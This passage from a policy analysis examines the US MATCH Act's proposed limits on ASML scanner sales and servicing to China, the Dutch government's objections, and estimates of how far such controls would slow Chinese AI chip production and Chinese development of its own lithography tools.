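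Stanciuc (2026), in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, reported that the government made its objections more public in November, telling Politico that the bill's reach over ASML's sales to China was unacceptable between partners. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) described this as a formal rejection on grounds of sovereignty and economic risk. Faisal reported that ASML had told investors to expect about 20 per cent of its 2026 revenue from China. The government therefore had a commercial reason to object as well as one of principle.

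The Dutch then took their case directly to Congress. At the start of December, parliament sent a letter warning that the restrictions could undermine the technological lead that Washington wanted to protect (The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026)). On 4 December, the day after Scott's endorsement, Prime Minister Rob Jetten announced that the cabinet would write too. He called the bill "extraordinarily unwise" and unnecessary given existing rules and agreements (Nieuws.nl's *Kabinet waarschuwt VS voor beperkingen ASML* (2026)). He said that several European countries supported the Dutch position and that Europe must be able to decide its own economic future.

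As Jetten says, ASML already needs a Dutch licence to send China its most important machines. Dutch officials can still approve those sales, and the act is meant to make such approvals rare.

The sponsors reply that diplomacy comes first. In the Senate bill, Ricketts and his co-sponsors describe an agreement, with positive incentives for allies, as "the best and most sustainable path to alignment". American controls would apply to an ally's exports only after talks had failed. If the ally later adopted matching controls, the United States could lift its own, and ASML would again deal with the Dutch government.

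The agencies "may" end their controls once an ally matches them, but they don't have to. In the House texts, the servicing requirement isn't limited to countries that failed to match, so a Dutch company might need an American servicing licence because Japan had missed the deadline. The Senate bill avoids this problem by judging each country separately.

The sponsors also define matching American controls by results. In 2024, the Dutch government ended American licensing of a scanner by listing it under its own controls. Under the MATCH Act, it would also have to refuse licences about as often as Washington would. In the rewritten House text, American officials would have to reimpose their controls within 60 days if they judged that an ally had materially weakened its own, "including through licensing administration policies or practices". The Dutch government would still issue ASML's licences,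 but American officials would assess its decisions.

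## Would using the leverage slow China's AI chipmaking?

The MATCH Act's sponsors assume that China will make fewer AI chips if it gets fewer scanners or can't get its existing ones serviced. Researchers in AI governance have for years made a broader argument, that governments can regulate computing power more easily than data or algorithms. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Sastry, Heim and colleagues, makes this case on the grounds that computing power depends on physical chips, which officials can detect, count and withhold, and which only a few companies can make.

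Lithography is among the most concentrated parts of the chipmaking supply chain. ASML sells every EUV scanner and, by one 2024 estimate, 98.7 per cent of immersion scanners. SMIC has no known EUV machines, so it makes its most advanced chips by multi-patterning on immersion scanners. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, China now makes all its advanced chips with ASML machines already installed there.

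*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) sets out what governments would need to stop dangerous AI development together. A country that could secretly make its own AI chips would undermine such a halt, and doing so is harder for a country that depends on ASML. But a coordinated halt would also bind American companies, whereas Washington has used lithography controls to stay ahead of China. Slowing one country doesn't slow AI development everywhere.

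### What China's scanners can already produce

Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, argue for tighter controls in *The Lithography Loophole* (2026). They want a countrywide presumption of denial for advanced scanners, thresholds based on what a machine can do, and limits on servicing. If diplomacy fails, they would extend the foreign direct product rule (FDPR) to scanners made by allies as "a last resort", and they cite Cymer's products as a ground for doing so.

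The American Enterprise Institute's (AEI) legal argument is loose. It describes a foreign direct product rule (FDPR) as a way to reach Dutch machines that contain American components, which is closer to the de minimis rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security also already has an FDPR that covers ASML's advanced scanners, so in practice AEI's last resort would mean removing the Dutch exemption from that rule.

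AEI's estimate of China's capacity starts with the 129 immersion scanners that ASML shipped worldwide in 2024. Chinese buyers took about 70 per cent of them, or roughly 90 machines. A scanner that printed 275 wafers an hour nonstop for a year would complete 2.4 million passes, each of which exposes a whole wafer once. AEI concludes that the 90 machines could support "several million" wafers of 7-nanometre-class chips.

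The estimate still holds under the more realistic assumptions that the scanners print 60 per cent of the time and each wafer needs 40 immersion passes. Forty is reasonable because AEI counts about a dozen critical layers that need two to four exposures each, or 24 to 48 in total.

90 machines × 2.4 million passes = 216 million passes a year

216 million × 0.6 ÷ 40 = about 3.2 million wafers a year

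If a chipmaker also used immersion scanners for the less demanding layers, a wafer might need 100 passes, and the total would fall to 1.3 million.

Even that is far more than Huawei, SMIC's main customer for AI chips, would need. AEI reports that Huawei's target for 2026 is 1.6 million logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing. If 60 large dies fit on a wafer and only 20 per cent of them work, Huawei would need about 133,000 wafers. Four scanners could print those if each wafer took 40 passes, and ten could if each took 100.

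The number of scanners in China therefore probably doesn't limit Huawei today, although SMIC can't use machines that belong to other companies. Makers of memory and older types of chip also need immersion scanners. AEI identifies two other bottlenecks, memory and the packaging that joins memory and logic into a finished accelerator. It puts China's output at 1 to 2 per cent of the capacity of the American-led chip industry. Huawei reportedly shipped 800,000 AI accelerators in 2025, but most used dies that TSMC had made before American sanctions took effect.

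Poor yields (low shares of working chips) also limit China's chipmaking. AEI says SMIC's 5-nanometre process costs 40 to 50 per cent more than TSMC's, with yields as low as 20 per cent. Both figures come from a March 2025 news item on TechPowerUp, a hardware site, so they are weak evidence. Assuming the extra cost is per wafer and TSMC's yield is 80 per cent, each working SMIC chip would cost about six times as much as TSMC's. A company with state support and no better supplier might still pay that.

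A ban on new scanners would therefore do little to reduce China's AI chip output in the ban's first year or two. It would matter more later, if Chinese companies solved their memory and packaging problems and tried to expand. Restricting servicing could have an effect sooner, because it would apply to machines already in use. AEI says these machines need specialised maintenance about every six months. They also need new discharge chambers from Cymer, although Chinese chipmakers could stockpile chambers before a restriction began.

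### Would a ban speed up Chinese scanners?

ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, told reporters in October that the MATCH Act would speed up China's development of rival technology (Zhang 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*). ASML has a commercial interest in saying so.

The argument that a ban would help Chinese toolmakers still has some merit. A new scanner improves when chipmakers run real wafers through it and tell the toolmaker what goes wrong. Chinese chipmakers have mostly avoided domestic scanners because ASML's machines print faster and waste fewer wafers. A ban would leave them with fewer alternatives to domestic scanners.

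But Beijing is already pushing them in that direction. Since the end of 2025, companies adding chipmaking capacity in China have had to buy at least half their equipment from domestic suppliers, Tom's Hardware reports. The current phase of China's national chip fund has about $48 billion to invest, and lithography is one of its explicit targets. The MATCH Act would add to an already strong incentive.

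More money and demand also probably couldn't produce a competitive scanner quickly. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026) uses ASML's history to estimate when Chinese machines will enter large-scale commercial production. One method starts from the date China began and adds the time the global industry needed to develop the technology. The other matches China's best prototype to an old ASML machine and adds the years ASML needed from that point.

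| Method | Immersion DUV for 7 nm chips | EUV for 5 nm chips |
|---|---|---|
| Time the industry needed | 2032–2038 | 2038–2044 |
| Time ASML needed from a similar machine | 2033–2036 | 2037–2039 |

These ranges are starting points, and they rest almost entirely on one company's experience. China could move faster because it knows which of ASML's approaches worked and can recruit people who worked on them. Low and colleagues also expect AI to help with software, simulation and experiments, though they consider the size of that effect a major uncertainty. Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis predicted in March 2026 that China would have fully domestic DUV machines by 2030. China could also be slower, because its suppliers of optics and photoresist have far less experience than ASML's.

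In July 2026 news broke that a state-owned company, Shanghai Aishengna, had started making immersion scanners. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026) called this mass production, an overstatement. The company planned to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware, and the first customers will use them for testing. ASML delivers about 130 immersion scanners in a typical year. Delays at Japanese parts suppliers have held back Aishengna's output, and Japan could cut off those parts. Even if Aishengna meets its 2027 target with machines that work as well as ASML's, it will deliver fewer than a quarter as many as China bought from ASML in 2024.

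### What happens if ASML's engineers leave?

@lithos_graphein (2026), a pseudonymous engineer with 30 years in lithography, objects to the servicing restrictions in particular. In *Lithography War*, the engineer argues that if ASML had to abandon its service contracts, China would gain about 350 immersion scanners, worth more than $25 billion, to take apart. The scanners also generate performance data that even the chipmakers running them can't see. If a Chinese toolmaker such as Aishengna took over the servicing and obtained this data, it could learn how ASML improves its scanners.

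The engineer would rather let ASML keep selling China some immersion scanners. The engineer considers Nikon's scanners as good as ASML's, yet Nikon can't get them into advanced factories. Chinese start-ups would have the same trouble as long as their customers could buy from ASML. Meanwhile, the chips China makes on its current machines would become obsolete, so the engineer thinks time favors Washington.

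One weakness in this argument is that Chinese companies can already open the scanners they own. Tom's Hardware reports that chipmakers have used outside engineers and grey-market parts to modify older ASML machines. Wccftech, citing The National Interest, also reports that technicians broke an ASML DUV machine while taking it apart and had to ask ASML for help. The sourcing is thin, but the story suggests that a service contract might discourage tampering because the owner needs ASML to repair any damage. Without a contract, a chipmaker would have less reason to avoid tampering, but it would also have no help from ASML when a scanner failed.

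Chiu (2026), in *Washington's Overlooked Leverage Over China's Chip Ambitions*, argues, on the contrary, that continued servicing by American and allied companies is speeding up progress on China's own immersion scanners. He counts 343 DUV machines that China relies on for advanced chipmaking, close to the engineer's figure.

In *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China*, Gilli, Gilli and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed public account of what reverse engineering can achieve. They accept that a captured machine would reveal some design choices and help engineers copy particular parts. It is harder to get thousands of parts to work together, because each one produces heat, vibration or contamination that can disturb the others. ASML and its suppliers learned to do this over decades of testing and failure. Much of the knowledge isn't written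 down, and no single employee has all of it. One engineer, for example, prevented a breakdown after feeling a slight distortion in a cooling hose.

This answers only part of the engineer's argument. Gilli and his co-authors were writing about EUV, and immersion scanners are simpler. A competitor would also learn more from 350 working machines and their data than from one smuggled machine. But Gilli and his co-authors point out that China still hasn't matched the immersion scanners of the late 2000s, even though its chipmakers have had ASML machines to study for years.

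The disagreement is largely about time. AEI is worried about the AI chips that China will make in the next few years, while the engineer is more concerned about who will control lithography in the 2030s. Washington might accept faster Chinese toolmaking later in exchange for fewer Chinese chips now if near-term computing power will decide the contest over AI, but that could be a bad trade if the contest lasts for decades. Under the reported compromise on the MATCH Act, officials could take a middle course by licensing enough servicing to keep ASML's engineers in Chinese factories while refusing upgrades.

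### Who could replace Cymer?

The quickest replacement for Cymer's DUV lasers would come from Japan's Gigaphoton, so restricting Cymer's lasers and parts would work much better with Japan's cooperation. Without it, Aishengna could buy Gigaphoton lasers for its own machines. Replacing the laser in an installed ASML scanner would be harder, because the new laser would have to work with ASML's optics and control software.

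China also has makers of excimer lasers, including Beijing Keyi Hongyuan Optoelectronics. Outsiders cannot easily judge how close they are to Cymer. Nobody has published throughput figures for Aishengna's scanners, which would help show how well the scanners' light sources perform. A servicing ban would help the Chinese laser makers by creating a market for replacement laser parts in hundreds of ASML machines.

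In EUV, Chinese light sources are much further behind. In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, showed a 15-watt prototype that it said was 90 per cent domestic. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) estimates that it is three to five years from mass production. ASML's customers had 11-watt sources in 2012 and have 600-watt sources now. A group at Harbin Institute of Technology has reached about 100 watts by a different method, heating the tin with an electrical discharge. ASML chose a more complex design because it was expected to produce more power, and only one EUV scanner with a discharge source was ever delivered, to the Belgian research centre imec in 2011, according to TechInsights' *China's EUV "DeepSeek Moment"*.

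ASML's history suggests that the remaining work could take years. Chipmakers began commercial production with its EUV scanners in 2019, seven years after the 11-watt sources, and ASML had Cymer's engineers and money from its own largest customers. China has recruited some of the same expertise. Lin Nan, ASML's former head of light-source technology according to EurAsian Times's summary of a Reuters investigation, now leads a team in Shanghai that filed eight patents on EUV sources in 18 months. Tom's Hardware reports that the team's source converts 3.42 per cent of the laser's energy into usable EUV light, and that a commercial source needs to convert about 5.5 per cent.

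Lin was among the recruits to a government programme that Reuters described in December 2025. Its engineers had finished a prototype EUV machine in Shenzhen early that year, partly with components from older ASML machines. About 100 recent graduates worked on reverse-engineering components. The prototype had produced EUV light but not a working chip. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. Tom's Hardware also mentions reports of a prototype built around an "intercepted Cymer light source", but it doesn't give their source, so they don't establish that China has one.

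Six months after the Reuters investigation, the Trump administration told ASML it suspected that a complete EUV machine had reached China, according to people familiar with the matter cited by Bloomberg (Chen, 2026, *US raises alarm over possible EUV machine in China*). ASML denied ever shipping an EUV scanner to China and called the rumours "inaccurate and damaging to our reputation" (Shilov, 2026, *ASML denies US government report that its EUV chipmaking tool was shipped*). By late July nobody had published evidence for the allegation.

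If China did have an EUV scanner, it would be more useful for study than for making chips. An EUV scanner needs constant calibration, spare parts and software updates from ASML. It also needs specialised photoresist, most of which comes from a few Japanese companies. Gilli and colleagues expect that China would have to develop substitutes for these supplies alongside the machine itself.

The American start-up xLight is trying to replace Cymer's EUV source. It plans to generate EUV light with a particle accelerator and a free-electron laser, then send it to ASML scanners inside a chip factory. In December 2025 the Commerce Department signed a letter of intent to invest up to $150 million in the company. If xLight succeeds, ASML will depend less on Cymer's technology, but Washington won't lose leverage, because the new source will also be American. A successful Chinese accelerator source would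 weaken that leverage. Tsinghua University is working on one, but it is still a research project.

### Could ASML design out American parts?

ASML has a better chance of removing American lasers from its DUV scanners than from its EUV scanners. It could buy from Gigaphoton, or build Cymer's existing designs in Europe or Asia. Either way, it would have to find suppliers for the laser's parts, and chipmakers would have to test the new source before using it in production. Any estimate of how long this would take is a guess, but two to four years seems plausible for a DUV laser that already works.

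Moving the EUV source would probably take longer, because ASML still develops it near San Diego and would have to move or replace the people who understand it. The source took seven years to go from 11 watts to commercial production, which is a rough upper estimate because ASML would be relocating a working design instead of inventing one. Neither move could be finished within the 150 days that the MATCH Act would reportedly give allies.

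ASML couldn't escape the December 2024 rule on chips made with American tools just by removing Cymer's hardware. It would also have to trace the chips in parts from its roughly 5,100 suppliers and find replacements made in factories that use no American equipment. Doing this to protect its sales to China would take enormous effort, and it could damage ASML's relations with the US government and with American customers such as Intel.

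ASML is more likely to reduce its exposure gradually, for example by putting new laser production outside the United States. Washington could then no longer stop a Cymer light source at the American border.
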